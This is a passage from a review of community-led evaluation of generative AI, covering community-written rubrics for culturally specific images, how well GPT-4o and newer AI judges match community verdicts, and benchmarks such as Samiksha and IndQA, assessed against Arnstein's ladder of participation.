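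In practice the rule rejects fewer pictures than it might, because faults tend to occur together. When the researchers scored 50 new pictures of guide canes, 58% had an acceptable handle, 68% had the right overall shape, 80% had no decorative stripes, 82% were not deformed and 94% had a tip. All 50 had some white on the body, and none was a wooden walking stick. If the faults were independent, about 24% of the pictures would have had none, but 40% passed.

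### Which pictures passed

The researchers collected 50 new pictures of each object, ten from each of five image generators. The person who had led the workshops on an object applied its criteria by hand. (The team also tried an AI judge, but these figures come from people.)

| Object | GPT Image-1 | DALL·E 3 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Flux.1 Dev | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
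| Guide cane | 90% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| Pallanguzhi | 80% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Kasavu sari | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Mridangam | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Braille notetaker | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Snake boat | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only 44 of the 300 pictures passed, and 29 of those came from GPT Image-1, the newest generator, which dates from 2025. The researchers gave it simple prompts such as "a photo of a guide cane", while they gave the Stable Diffusion and Flux models fuller descriptions. Because the other generators are older, the overall pass rates are a poor guide to what current ones can do, and the large gap between GPT Image-1 and the rest suggests that such figures go out of date quickly.

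The zero for the snake boat is also easy to misread, because many of the pictures were partly right. Of the 50 pictures, 62% showed a boat that was long and narrow enough, and 46% had a suitably plain bow. But only one met the criterion for the shape of the stern, so at most one could have passed. A developer who saw only the zero might conclude that the generators had no idea what a snake boat was.

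The results for separate criteria are more useful than the pass rate because they show faults that a developer could try to fix and then measure again. All six of GPT Image-1's failed notetaker pictures had invalid braille, in which the dots did not form proper cells. Most of its failed drum pictures had decorative patterns on the body, which a mridangam should not have. None of the drum pictures from DALL·E 3, Flux or the Stable Diffusion models correctly showed the black disc in the middle of each drumhead, which is a more basic fault.

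### When GPT-4o writes the rubric

Workshops take time, and AI developers commonly ask a language model to write the criteria instead. Johnson and colleagues had GPT-4o write a rubric for each of the six objects and compared each one with the community's.

GPT-4o's worst criteria were those for the braille notetaker. They required "a screen or output display for visual feedback", which a blind user cannot read and which many notetakers lack. They also included "rows of raised dots", while the community's rubric specifies cells two dots wide and three or four high, because other arrangements are not readable braille. A generator trained to meet GPT-4o's criteria could get worse at drawing notetakers.

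Other mistakes were smaller. The rubric for the mridangam left out the black discs, which give the drum its tone, and allowed carvings that the community did not want. GPT-4o's rubric for the snake boat called for decorations such as colourful flags, while people from Kerala wanted a plain bow. The rubric for the pallanguzhi board required exactly seven pits in each row, though the number varies. The rubric for the Kasavu sari was nearly right, but it accepted silk as well as cotton.

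The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers took only one rubric per object from GPT-4o, which was released in 2024, and newer models may know more about these objects. The people who marked GPT-4o's rubrics had also helped to produce the rival ones. Their involvement matters little for the notetaker's screen, which is clearly a mistake, but it matters more for judgements about which missing details were essential.

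Johnson and colleagues argue that a community would still have a role if a model could describe every object perfectly, because its members also decide how they want to be seen. For example, braille notetakers can have either a standard or a braille keyboard. Blind participants preferred pictures with the braille keyboard, which emphasises touch and fits their campaign for public spending on accessible technology. The argument is sound, but the example also shows how easily such a preference gets lost. The final rubric accepts either keyboard, so a picture with the braille one scores no higher.

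Johnson and colleagues suggest that community members could correct a rubric written by a model, with full workshops only where the draft is badly wrong. This would save effort on objects like the sari, but people may be reluctant to criticise a finished draft. *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2026) describes six workshops in New York where 23 people examined an expert definition of erasure. The term covers speech that disempowers a group by, for example, denying its existence, its suffering or its differences from other groups. Participants who saw the finished definition tended to say that it looked reasonable. Nguyen and colleagues therefore advise facilitators to collect people's own ideas first, then ask directly what the definition is missing.

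### Do the criteria reproduce the members' verdicts?

Johnson and colleagues checked the rubrics by applying them to 84 pictures from the workshops and comparing the results with the majority's verdicts. The results matched the verdicts for 90% of the pictures of canes and notetakers and 83% of the pictures of the Indian objects.

These figures are less impressive than they look, for two reasons. First, participants' comments on these same pictures had shaped the criteria, so a good match was likely. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would use new pictures and new verdicts. Second, the majority rejected most of the pictures, so a test that failed every picture would have matched the majority on 71% of them, compared with about 85% for the rubrics.

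The problem is clearest with the mridangam, where participants accepted two of the 16 pictures and the rubric passed none, yet the rubric and the participants "agreed" on 88%. The Kasavu sari gives better evidence because participants accepted half of its pictures. The rubric passed five of those eight and none of the ones they rejected. The boat's rubric was stricter than the people whose judgement it was based on. They accepted four pictures, and it passed only one. Part of the difference arises because the researchers counted "needs improvement", the middle answer in the Indian workshops, as acceptance.

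A test should also give the same result when someone else applies it. For each object, a second researcher who had not worked with the participants scored the 50 new pictures. The two scorers agreed on every boat, but only because both failed them all. For the guide cane, where passes and failures were more balanced, they agreed on only 64% of the pictures.

Some of the disagreements came from loose wording. The cane's body must have "sections" that are white, and one scorer took the plural to mean at least two. Others came from things the facilitator knew but had not written down. The Kasavu sari must not have "heavy embellishments", but the second scorer rejected any decoration. The facilitator remembered that participants had accepted patterns woven into the gold border and objected only to extra decoration on the body. Example pictures and clearer wording would probably fix much of this,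 and Johnson and colleagues recommend both.

A few criteria would remain difficult to check. For example, the mridangam must be made of jackwood and its heads of goat, cow or buffalo skin, but a picture may not show which materials were used.

### When members disagree

Participants disagreed with one another about a third of the workshop pictures. The share ranged from 13% for the snake boat to 63% for pallanguzhi.

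Participants could not agree on whether red reflective tape was appropriate in a picture of a guide cane. A red band often signals that the user is both deaf and blind. The researchers left the tape out of the rubric, whereas GPT-4o had made a red band compulsory.

A test based only on agreement could favour views that are already dominant. Johnson and colleagues concede this risk, but they point out that no formal measure can reflect every view within a varied community, and that their rubrics cover only the features participants agreed were most essential.

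The objection is partly right. Dropping a disputed criterion is gentler than putting it to a vote. If the researchers had followed a majority that disliked red tape, every cane with tape would fail. Without the criterion, canes can pass with or without tape. But dropping it also leaves people with a specific complaint unprotected. A generator that put a red band on every white cane would wrongly suggest that every user was deafblind. The pictures could still pass, even though deafblind people would have good reason to object.

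The groups were also small. Four people discussed pallanguzhi, so one person's opinion could decide whether a feature counted as disputed. The researchers did not treat participants as representatives of their whole community, but a developer using the finished rubric might easily do so.

Johnson and colleagues name two alternatives for later work. One is to keep the discussion going until the group agrees. This could clear up misunderstandings, but it could also wear down a minority. In Kiden and colleagues' Nigerian group, where two men accepted a picture that the only woman found demeaning, a consensus might have hidden her objection. The other is a measure that allows more than one right answer. It could, for example, report what share of members would accept a picture, or give separate scores for blind and deafblind people. That would preserve the disagreement, but it would require more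 participants, and the developer would still have to decide which score to act on.

Nguyen and colleagues used disagreement in a third way, to find where a definition was unclear. Their participants compared two announcements of women-only events. They judged the first to be exclusionary but not erasure. The second added that trans women should make their own spaces "instead of invading ours", and participants judged it to be erasure because it denied that trans women are women. Through such comparisons, participants concluded that exclusion is erasure when it denies a group recognition or reinforces its low position, a distinction the experts' list had not made clear.

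The same approach might have filled the gap left by the red tape. Participants could have considered whether the tape is right when the prompt mentions a deafblind user and wrong when it does not, which would have given the researchers a conditional criterion. Nguyen and colleagues did not build an instrument from their refined definition, so it is unknown whether the refinements would improve the scores. Their participants also leaned politically liberal, and a more conservative group might have reached a different definition.

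### Judgements that do not fit a checklist

Some scholars doubt that measurement suits this kind of knowledge. One criticism of Adcock and Collier's approach to concepts is that it favours the meanings that matter to researchers over those that matter to the people they study. In a later reflection, Adcock defends the approach but accepts that its standard of validity does not apply to interpretive research, whose practitioners generally do not think they are measuring anything. Geertz's work on winks and sheep belongs to that tradition.

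Johnson and colleagues answer part of this criticism, since their definitions start from what community members said. But the researchers still decided which remarks became criteria, and they asked the British participants to judge only the object, not the scene around it. A correctly drawn guide cane would pass even if the person holding it looked helpless and lost. The researchers acknowledge that whole scenes need further work.

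A checklist for single outputs also cannot detect a pattern across many of them. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants about a system that kept writing love stories about heterosexual couples when the user had not specified the characters. One participant thought it would be erasure if the system still made the same assumption after a hundred prompts. Each story could be faultless on its own, so a test would have to score the whole set, for example by counting how many of a hundred stories are about heterosexual couples, and the community would have to say what proportion it accepts.

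## Can an AI model judge on a community's behalf?

An AI model can apply a community's standards to some outputs, but its performance varies so much that a developer needs the community's own judgements to find out which ones. In tests from 2026, the same AI judge could match one community's opinions closely and a neighbouring community's much less well.

Developers want AI judges mainly because careful human judgement is slow and expensive. Ochieng and colleagues gave their 19 evaluators an hour's introduction, a week of practice on 20 stories and an hour's discussion before scoring began. This produced scores for about 40 stories per community. The evaluators would have to start again with each new version of the model, whereas an AI judge could score the new stories the same day under the same instructions. Johnson and colleagues say that the makers of general-purpose models must prioritise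 among thousands of communities, and concede that workshops like theirs are not feasible on that scale.

### How 82% agreement can mean very little

Johnson and colleagues gave GPT-4o each of their 300 new pictures, along with the criteria from the workshops, and asked it to answer 1 or 0 for each criterion. They ran GPT-4o five times per picture, averaged the results, and compared the averages with the labels of the researcher who had led the workshops on that object. GPT-4o agreed with the researcher on 78% to 88% of the pictures, depending on the object.

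For the braille notetaker, GPT-4o agreed with the researcher 82% of the time. Rejecting every picture would have produced 92% agreement, because only 4 of the 50 were appropriate. GPT-4o accepted 65% of the appropriate pictures, or about 2.6 when averaged across runs, and 17% of the 46 inappropriate ones, or about 7.8. Roughly three in four of the pictures it accepted were therefore inappropriate.

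The same calculation for all six objects gives these approximate results:

| Object | Appropriate pictures, out of 50 | GPT-4o's agreement with the researcher | Agreement from rejecting everything | Share of GPT-4o's accepted pictures that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 20 | 84% | 60% | 77% |
| Pallanguzhi | 9 | 78% | 82% | 33% |
| Kasavu sari | 6 | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| Mridangam | 5 | 84% | 90% | 36% |
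| Braille notetaker | 4 | 82% | 92% | 25% |
| Snake boat | 0 | 83% | 100% | 0% |

GPT-4o did better than simply rejecting every picture for only one of the six objects, the guide cane. It accepted about 68 pictures across all six, more than half of which the researchers had rejected.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that accounts for this problem. It is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance given their overall pass rates, and 1 when they always agree. GPT-4o's kappa is about 0.7 for the guide cane, 0.3 for the notetaker and 0 for the snake boat.

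On five of the six objects, the second human scorer agreed with the first more often than GPT-4o did. The exception was the guide cane, where the second scorer agreed with the first on only 64% of the pictures and GPT-4o agreed with the first more often.

The judge was too lenient on five objects and too strict on pallanguzhi, where it rejected about seven of the nine good pictures. Only those nine showed suitable playing pieces (cowrie shells or tamarind seeds), which GPT-4o usually failed to recognise. Johnson and colleagues point out that the two errors need different remedies. A developer might clarify or relax a criterion when the judge rejects good pictures, and tighten or expand it when the judge accepts bad ones.

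### What GPT-4o could and could not see

The six rubrics contain 48 criteria. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers more than 80% of the time on 44% of them and less than half the time on 10%.

The judge's best-known success is on the colour of the guide cane, where it scored 98%. However, all 50 canes had some white on them, so the score doesn't show whether the judge would notice a cane without any. It did much worse when there were faults to find. It caught about one of the nine deformed canes, and it passed every pallanguzhi picture on the size of the playing pieces, though the researcher had failed 40% of them.

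Of the notetaker's features, valid braille caused the most disagreement. The researcher found properly formed cells in 10% of the pictures and GPT-4o found them in 66%, and they agreed on only 39%. Agreement was also low on the shape of the snake boat's stern (43%) and the skin of the drumheads (46%), which people struggle to identify from a picture too. Many of the criteria that GPT-4o judged poorly were highly important to community members.

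The final verdicts were better than these figures suggest because one fault is enough to fail a picture. A notetaker with nonsensical braille often had another fault, such as a missing keyboard, and the judge could reject it for that. This help disappears as image generators improve. When the newest generator, GPT Image-1, got a notetaker wrong, the braille was always invalid, and GPT-4o detected invalid braille only about a third of the time. A judge may therefore become less reliable as pictures improve, and training a generator to score well with this judge would do little to improve its braille.

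Johnson and colleagues did not try to maximize GPT-4o's performance, and newer models probably interpret images better, so the individual percentages matter less than the method for checking them.

### Right order, wrong level

Ochieng and colleagues used newer models as judges: GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and two sizes of Qwen 3.5. Each judge received the stories, their pictures and the same scoring guide as the human evaluators. The researchers averaged each judge's scores over three runs and compared the result with the community's average score.

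They compared the judge's scores with people's in two ways. Correlation measures whether the judge gives higher scores to the stories that people score higher. It is 1 when the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Calibration is whether the judge's scores are about as high or low as people's.

| Community | Evaluators | Evaluators' average score | GPT-5.5's average score | Correlation, lowest to highest of five judges | Agreement between single evaluators |
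|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | 6 | 66 | 62 | 0.82 to 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Hausa | 3 | 57 | 60 | 0.67 to 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kikuyu | 4 | 76 | 61 | 0.50 to 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Xichangana | 4 | 25 | 61 | 0.39 to 0.51 | 0.33 |
| AmaXhosa | 2 | 63 | 63 | 0.26 to 0.40 | 0.63 |

All five AI judges agreed much more closely with Luo evaluators than with Kikuyu evaluators, even though both groups live in Kenya and the stories about both were in English. A developer who had tested a judge only with Luo evaluators would have overestimated how well it reflected Kikuyu opinion.

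None of the AmaXhosa correlations was statistically significant after correction. The researchers ran 25 comparisons, five judges in five communities, and some would look strong by chance, so they set a stricter threshold for each one. With 40 stories, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to pass. The AmaXhosa correlations were all positive but below that threshold, and they are consistent with anything from almost no relationship to a moderate one. These results give developers no good reason to rely on the judges, though they don't show that the judges were guessing.

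The judges were also poorly calibrated on the Xichangana stories, scoring them about 35 to 45 points too high. Suppose evaluators give three stories 20, 25 and 30, and a judge gives them 60, 65 and 70. The correlation is perfect, and subtracting 40 from each of the judge's scores makes them correct. If another judge gives the same stories 30, 20 and 25, its average is right, but it scores the worst story highest, and subtracting a constant wouldn't fix the order. For the Xichangana stories, subtracting about 40 points would correct the average but leave the correlations between 0.39 and 0.51, because subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation.

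GPT-5.5's average score was between 60 and 63 in every community, while the evaluators' averages ranged from 25 to 76. GPT-5.5 may have failed to detect that the Xichangana stories were much worse, or the Xichangana evaluators may have been stricter. Nobody scored another community's stories, so stricter scoring can't be ruled out. In either case, applying a single pass mark to GPT-5.5's scores would give results that conflict with the evaluators' scores. With a pass mark of 50, the average story would pass everywhere, including in Mozambique, where evaluators gave scores that the guide reserves for weak or generic use of cultural detail. Raising the pass mark to 65 would fail the average Kikuyu story, even though the Kikuyu evaluators gave their stories the highest average score.

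### When people disagree with one another

An AI judge can match a community's opinion only as closely as the evaluators' scores capture it. Ochieng and colleagues measured agreement between evaluators with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between stories rather than from differences between evaluators. For a single evaluator, the correlation was 0.81 among the Hausa and 0.33 among the Xichangana.

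Averaging several people's scores cancels out some of the disagreement, which raises the Xichangana figure to 0.66. Even a judge that matched the community's true opinion exactly would then have an expected correlation of only about 0.81, the square root of 0.66. The judges' best result, 0.51, is less poor when compared with 0.81 instead of 1. The Xichangana scores also clustered tightly around 25, so there was little difference for a judge to detect. Evaluators agreed that the stories were bad but not on which were slightly less bad.

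Disagreement between evaluators does not explain the AmaXhosa result. Individual AmaXhosa evaluators agreed with each other as well as individual Luo evaluators did, and a judge could reach a correlation of up to about 0.88 with their averaged scores. However, there were only two AmaXhosa evaluators, both women in their late twenties. Their scores might reflect their own tastes, so a judge's agreement or disagreement with them might not extend to other AmaXhosa people, such as older people.

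*CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) found a clearer link between how much people agree with each other and how closely AI judges match them. Five people in each of 12 countries and four AI judges labelled 31 short scenarios about chatbot behaviour, including whether a reply stereotypes someone or encourages a delusion. The judges came closest to the majority in the countries where people agreed most among themselves, such as Nigeria. Majorities in all 12 countries gave the same answer to only one of the 11 underlying questions. On four questions, the majority answered yes in some countries and no in others, so a judge with one fixed standard would disagree with the majority in at least one country.

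Judges and evaluators can also agree on scores for different reasons. In the story experiment, both marked the passages that fitted the culture. On a scale from 0 to 1, the passages marked in two runs of the same judge overlapped by 0.78 on average and those marked by two evaluators by 0.42, but the overlap between judges and evaluators was only about 0.22. The measures are not quite the same, and the judges tended to mark longer passages. But the overlap was just as low for the Luo stories, where the scores matched well. The judges may have reached the right scores by noticing different things from the evaluators, which might not work for another kind of story. The judges' consistency doesn't show that they are right, since a judge can repeat the same mistake every time.

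### Better with a rule than with a silence

That comparison covered only details that fitted. *JuICE* (2026) tested whether judges can find errors. Forty-four native speakers and two AI models marked errors in 1,050 stories, lists of ideas and pieces of advice for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. An error counted only if the people who checked it agreed. One story described jasmine as a pleasant city smell, but Indonesians associate the scent with funerals.

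The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the errors, and fewer than half of the passages it flagged were confirmed errors. One reader may have considered some of the other flagged passages errors too, because a single objection was enough to exclude an error. Models had also helped to find the errors, which may have made the test easier for similar models. No judge caught more than 48% of the errors that people had found on their own.

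The AI judges were best at catching bad grammar and errors in cultural claims that anyone could check. They were worst at noticing when necessary cultural context was missing, and even the six strongest caught only 19% to 31% of these errors. This is a serious weakness, because African evaluators complained about stories that had no mistakes but included nothing of their culture.

*JuICE* also reports the reverse of the notetaker problem. When asked whether a sentence contained an error, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 85% of the time, but it recognised only 24% of the faulty sentences. Most sentences had no errors, so a judge could score well by rarely objecting.

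Fluency seems much easier for an AI model to judge than cultural truth. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions about the Igbo of southern Nigeria, such as how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five pieces. AI judges agreed with human scores for language quality but failed to assess whether the answers were culturally true.

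*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) is one of two other studies with better results. It had AI judges label 250 cultural items from South Korea, Japan, Spain, the United States and Germany. Their kappa with human labels was 0.72 for GPT-5.2 and 0.77 for Gemini 3 Flash. All five countries have produced an enormous amount of digital text, so a developer should not expect the same agreement among the AmaXhosa, who have produced far less.

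In *The Culture Within* (2026), the AI judges only had to decide whether an answer followed a written norm. Two judges agreed with human annotators on about 86% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.72 or 0.73. They were stricter than the annotators, who agreed 96% of the time when a judge found that an answer followed the norm. This is good evidence that a judge can compare an answer with a rule, but not that the rule is right or covers everything that matters. *JuICE* describes an answer that recommended black garlic in chocolate truffles as a Korean dessert. The answer passed a check against the documented norm that Korean garlic bread is often sweet, but Korean readers knew of no such dessert.

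### Do examples from the community help?

Ochieng and colleagues deliberately gave their judges no examples of how each community scores stories. Adding such examples is an obvious improvement, and Lee, Sharma and colleagues tried something similar with pictures in *Jury Duty* (2026).

Five American and five mainland Chinese raters, all familiar with both cultures, scored 626 AI-generated pictures of food, clothes and buildings from 1 to 5. The researchers wrote questions that people in the two countries might answer differently. For example, Americans tend to associate convenience store food with low quality, while people in China may expect it to be fresh and reliable. Raters largely agreed within each group, but the two groups' scores had a correlation of −0.12, so no single set of scores could have satisfied both.

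The six AI judges, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rarely gave a 1 or a 2. American raters gave low scores to 213 of the pictures, but only 10% to 24% of each judge's scores for those pictures were as low. Telling the judges to answer as an American or a Chinese person moved their scores in the right direction, but not far enough.

The researchers then showed the judges five example pictures, one for each point on the scale, with scores from one of the groups. For pictures of Chinese subjects, the share of low scores did not rise, while the share of 5s rose by four to seven percentage points. The results were nearly the same whether the example scores came from Americans or Chinese people. A tendency to avoid low scores would also help explain why the judges in the African study scored the Xichangana stories so leniently.

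Examples worked somewhat better in *JuICE*, where they showed the judge model what kinds of error to look for. With definitions and examples, Gemma 4 31B found 6.8 percentage points more of the errors that require thick evaluation, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 60% to 52%. When the examples contained only grammatical and factual errors, the model got worse at finding most of the subtler kinds.

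These experiments leave much untested. Five scores without explanations give a judge far less information than an evaluator could, and the United States and China are not typical of the communities that need help. None of these studies gave a judge a small community's reasons along with its scores, or fine-tuned a judge on that community's judgements. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, is among the newest judges they tested, and later models may do better with the same instructions.

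### Checking a judge, one community at a time

Ochieng and colleagues propose that developers validate judges separately in each community and keep people for the cases that the judges get wrong. Lee and colleagues likewise recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately. Neither study sets out a full procedure, but their results and those of Johnson and colleagues suggest one:

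1. Ask several community members to score a fresh sample of outputs, which nobody used to write the criteria or instruct the judge. Include enough good ones. If only 8% of pictures are appropriate, as with the notetaker, a random sample would need about 375 pictures to contain 30 good ones, so it is better to seek them out and adjust the results afterwards.
2. Measure how far the members agree. If they agree poorly, find out whether the criteria are vague, the outputs are all equally bad, or people really want different things.
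3. Compare the judge with the members on each criterion. Report what share of the good outputs it accepts, what share of the faults it catches, and how it compares with a judge that rejects everything. For scores, report the correlation and the average gap.
4. If the order is right but the level is wrong, work out a correction on half of the sample and test it on the other half.
5. Decide which cases go to people, and repeat the check when either the judge or the generator changes.

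The fifth step depends on which mistakes do the most harm. Suppose a publisher wants a few good pictures of notetakers and can discard the rest. GPT-4o would select about 10 of the 50, and blind reviewers would have to examine only those. They would reject seven or eight and keep two or three. GPT-4o would already have rejected one or two other good pictures. Even a judge that is usually wrong when it accepts a picture can therefore save reviewers four-fifths of the work. The same arrangement would fail for pallanguzhi, because GPT-4o would discard seven of the nine good pictures before anyone saw them.

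If the harm comes from wrongly rejecting something, such as a story that a Kikuyu writer made with an AI tool, people should review the rejections. Whatever the harm, people should also handle the criteria that the judge assesses poorly and check a random sample of the outputs it accepts, because judges most often overlook missing context. In the story experiment, a developer might let a judge rank the Luo stories but would have to send all the AmaXhosa ones to people. For the Xichangana stories, the developer would first need a better generator.

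This procedure reduces the work for a community's members, but they still have to supply the first set of judgements and renew it from time to time. Most of the thousands of communities that Johnson and colleagues mention have supplied no judgements. For those communities, a developer cannot tell whether an AI judge's scores are as good as they were for the Luo or as doubtful as for the AmaXhosa.

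## What makes an evaluation community-led?

An evaluation is community-led when the community decides its aims, its criteria and how people use the results. Most of the studies described so far do not meet this definition. Even in Johnson and colleagues' one-off workshops, the researchers decided which remarks became criteria. A community has the most control when it owns the questions, the data and the results, and outsiders need its permission to use them.

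### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known scale of participation comes from town planning. Sherry Arnstein had advised the US government on involving residents in its programmes for poor neighbourhoods, and had seen officials hold many meetings that changed nothing. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she argued that participation means little unless it redistributes power, and she ranked eight kinds by how much power residents gain:

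| Rung | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Residents run the programme, and outsiders must negotiate to change it |
| 7. Delegated power | Residents have the deciding say over a plan or programme |
| 6. Partnership | Residents and officials share decisions under rules that neither can change alone |
| 5. Placation | A few residents get seats on a board, where others can outvote them |
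| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions but don't promise to act on them |
| 3. Informing | Officials announce their plans and residents have no real way to reply |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat the residents' attitudes as the problem |
| 1. Manipulation | Officials put residents on a powerless committee to win support |

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs of her ladder non-participation, the next three tokenism, and the top three citizen power. She admitted that the ladder was a simplification and that there might be 150 rungs in real life.

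The ladder is too coarse for AI evaluation in one respect, because it counts both scoring finished outputs and suggesting criteria as consultation, though suggesting criteria gives people much more influence over the test. A project can also be on different rungs for different decisions. For example, a community might write the questions while a company decides what to do with the scores.

### Two tests for India

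Samiksha tests how well chatbots answer health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) call it community-driven in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*. Three organisations ran it between June and August 2025: Microsoft Research India; the Collective Intelligence Project, which wants the public to have a say in governing AI; and Karya, which offers digital work to people with few opportunities.

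The researchers first interviewed representatives of five Indian civil-society organisations that work on health, four of which had already deployed chatbots. They asked what people want to know and what a good answer looks like. From their notes, they drew up eight topics, such as maternal health and senior care, plus a category for everything else, and wrote example questions. Karya then recruited 15 native speakers, five for each language, to write questions they would ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. The speakers produced 810 questions, and coordinators sent back any that were too general or sounded like a textbook.

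These questions are very different from those in a medical exam. One woman had her daughter by caesarean six years earlier, and everyone around her said it was time for another child. She wanted to know whether she could have a normal delivery. Another worker had heard from a friend that women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. A third asked what to do when the older women at home recommend breastfeeding immediately after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it. However, the researchers' examples influenced some of the questions, and one about a snakebite led to several questions about rat bites.

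The workers also adapted 260 questions from a real chatbot's logs into each language, but the researchers left these out of the test because many made little sense outside the original conversation. One was about how to take "the shadow pill", probably a mistranslation of Chhaya, an Indian contraceptive whose name means "shadow".

Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated each chatbot's answers as "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on four criteria: whether the answer was clear, was helpful, seemed accurate, and was complete without being long-winded. They recorded a voice note to explain each rating. They also compared pairs of answers and chose the one they personally preferred. The researchers decided against writing model answers because many of the questions have no single right answer, and official answers could bring back the institutional bias they wanted to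 avoid.

Human raters liked the answers from Qwen3, a Chinese model, best overall and those from Meta's Llama 3.1 least. Sarvam-M, from an Indian company, came second, though it was close to Qwen3 in Malayalam. All three models date from 2024 or 2025. Two AI judges scored the same answers, but their scores correlated with the human scores at only about 0.13.

The civil-society organisations wanted chatbots to begin by asking for missing details and to take account of the user's family and social circumstances, but the four criteria cover neither. Hamna and colleagues explain that they adapted the organisations' advice for non-expert evaluators and for chatbots that gave only one reply. That is a fair reason to leave out follow-up questions, but a native speaker who isn't a doctor can surely judge whether a chatbot's advice would work in an Indian household. Evaluators could still consider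 this when choosing between two answers, because they made that choice according to their own preferences.

Samiksha is mostly consultation on Arnstein's ladder, because the organisations and workers supplied the content but the research partners chose the final topics, the criteria and the models. Karya's role is closer to partnership, but Karya recruits the workers and does not represent India's patients.

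According to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), 261 Indian experts wrote and reviewed the benchmark's 2,278 questions in 12 languages, on subjects such as food, law, religion and sport. They include a Telugu actor with more than 750 films, a chess grandmaster and a Tamil poet who campaigns for caste equity. The experts also wrote a rubric for each question, which gave them more control over grading than Samiksha's workers, who had to use the same four criteria throughout. Each criterion in a rubric is worth a number of points, and an AI judge decides which ones an answer meets. If a rubric has criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, an answer that meets the first and last scores 70%.

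But OpenAI used its own models to filter the questions. It tried each one on GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, in some cases, GPT-5, and kept it only if most of them failed. This leaves room to measure progress, but it would also exclude a question that an expert considered essential if the models could already answer it. IndQA therefore measures how well models answer questions that most of OpenAI's models got wrong in 2025, and those may have little to do with what Indians most want from a chatbot.

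In November 2025, OpenAI reported that its models had improved significantly on Indian languages over the previous couple of years but still had "substantial room for improvement". It also warned that the selection of questions could disadvantage its models against competitors', and that scores can't be compared across languages because the questions differ. Newer models have since replaced the ones OpenAI tested.

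IndQA is also an unusually deep form of consultation. The experts decided what counted as a good answer to each question, but OpenAI decided the purpose of the test, which questions to keep and how to use the scores.

### "Who was their teacher?"

Public schools in Hawai'i must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and 22 of them offer programmes taught in Hawaiian. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) asked teachers there to design tools for auditing AI, which means checking its outputs for harm. In March 2025 they held four one-hour workshops with 22 teachers from two public elementary schools on O'ahu. About 40% of the teachers had used AI for tasks involving Hawaiian culture.

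The researchers showed teachers some outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini. One was a maths puzzle for Honolulu ten-year-olds about picking pineapples, a crop whose plantations played a part in the colonisation of Hawai'i. Some teachers thought taro would be a better choice. In another, a simulated Captain Cook described his voyages to Hawai'i as feats of navigation. In one of the teachers' own examples, ChatGPT was asked to organise the traditional stories for the school year and confused the story in which Maui finds the islands with the one in which he gets the sun.

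After this discussion, the teachers sketched the tools they wanted. One group wanted to trace where an output came from, but needed more than a link to the source. Proverbs and traditional stories have several legitimate interpretations, so these teachers decide whether to trust one by finding out who taught the person giving it. "You're always going back to who was their teacher?" one explained. Their tool would show a source's author and the author's teachers.

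Others wanted the tool to show which perspectives an answer included and which it left out. A teacher complained that AI presents the history of Hawai'i from the US government's side and asked where Queen Lili'uokalani's perspective was. Zhao and colleagues warn that if a tool presents the suppression of Hawaiian history as one viewpoint among several, a false account may look like a respectable opinion. A third proposal was to put a bright warning on doubtful outputs and let pupils report a bias and name its type themselves.

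The teachers wanted Native Hawaiian knowledge to count for more than it does in mainland textbooks, but they didn't want AI to depict only Native Hawaiians. Some objected that pictures of a modern classroom showed only Polynesian children, when perhaps 30% of the pupils at their own school were white.

The teachers' knowledge also varied. Those in one workshop had never heard of the *'ohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, so they could not tell that an AI picture of one was wrong. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another workshop rejected the picture but expected that many new teachers from the mainland would use it "without thinking twice". Zhao and colleagues suggest giving more weight to people with more cultural knowledge, rather than counting all opinions equally as a simple majority vote would. Newcomers would start with easier tasks and learn from the experts' decisions.

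The workshops were consultation, since the teachers proposed ideas and the researchers turned them into a design. All three researchers who analysed the transcripts were cultural outsiders, although two of the nine authors are Native Hawaiian. The proposed tool would be higher on the ladder, because a trusted community would host the reports and control access to them, but it is only a design.

Hawai'i also has a working example of greater control in its official test for pupils who are taught in Hawaiian, described in *Bridging Psychometric and Content Development Practices with AI* (Kūkea-Shultz and Brockmann, 2025). The test assesses children, not AI models, but the programme behind it has strict rules for using AI. Its statisticians can see when a question works badly, for example because strong pupils do no better on it than weak ones, but most of them cannot read Hawaiian. The question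 writers can read it but are not statisticians. In October 2025 the programme used two AI tools to help explain what was wrong with 58 questions that worked badly.

The programme's team must approve the plan for any AI project, and the test data must stay under community control. Question writers received AI-generated advice only after the team had accepted it. The team can stop the work at any stage, which is close to delegated power. It isn't full citizen control, because the US government uses the test to hold schools accountable and the AI tools belong to Google and Anthropic. Both authors work for the programme or under contract to it, so this is an insiders' account.

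### What it took to collect 765 dishes

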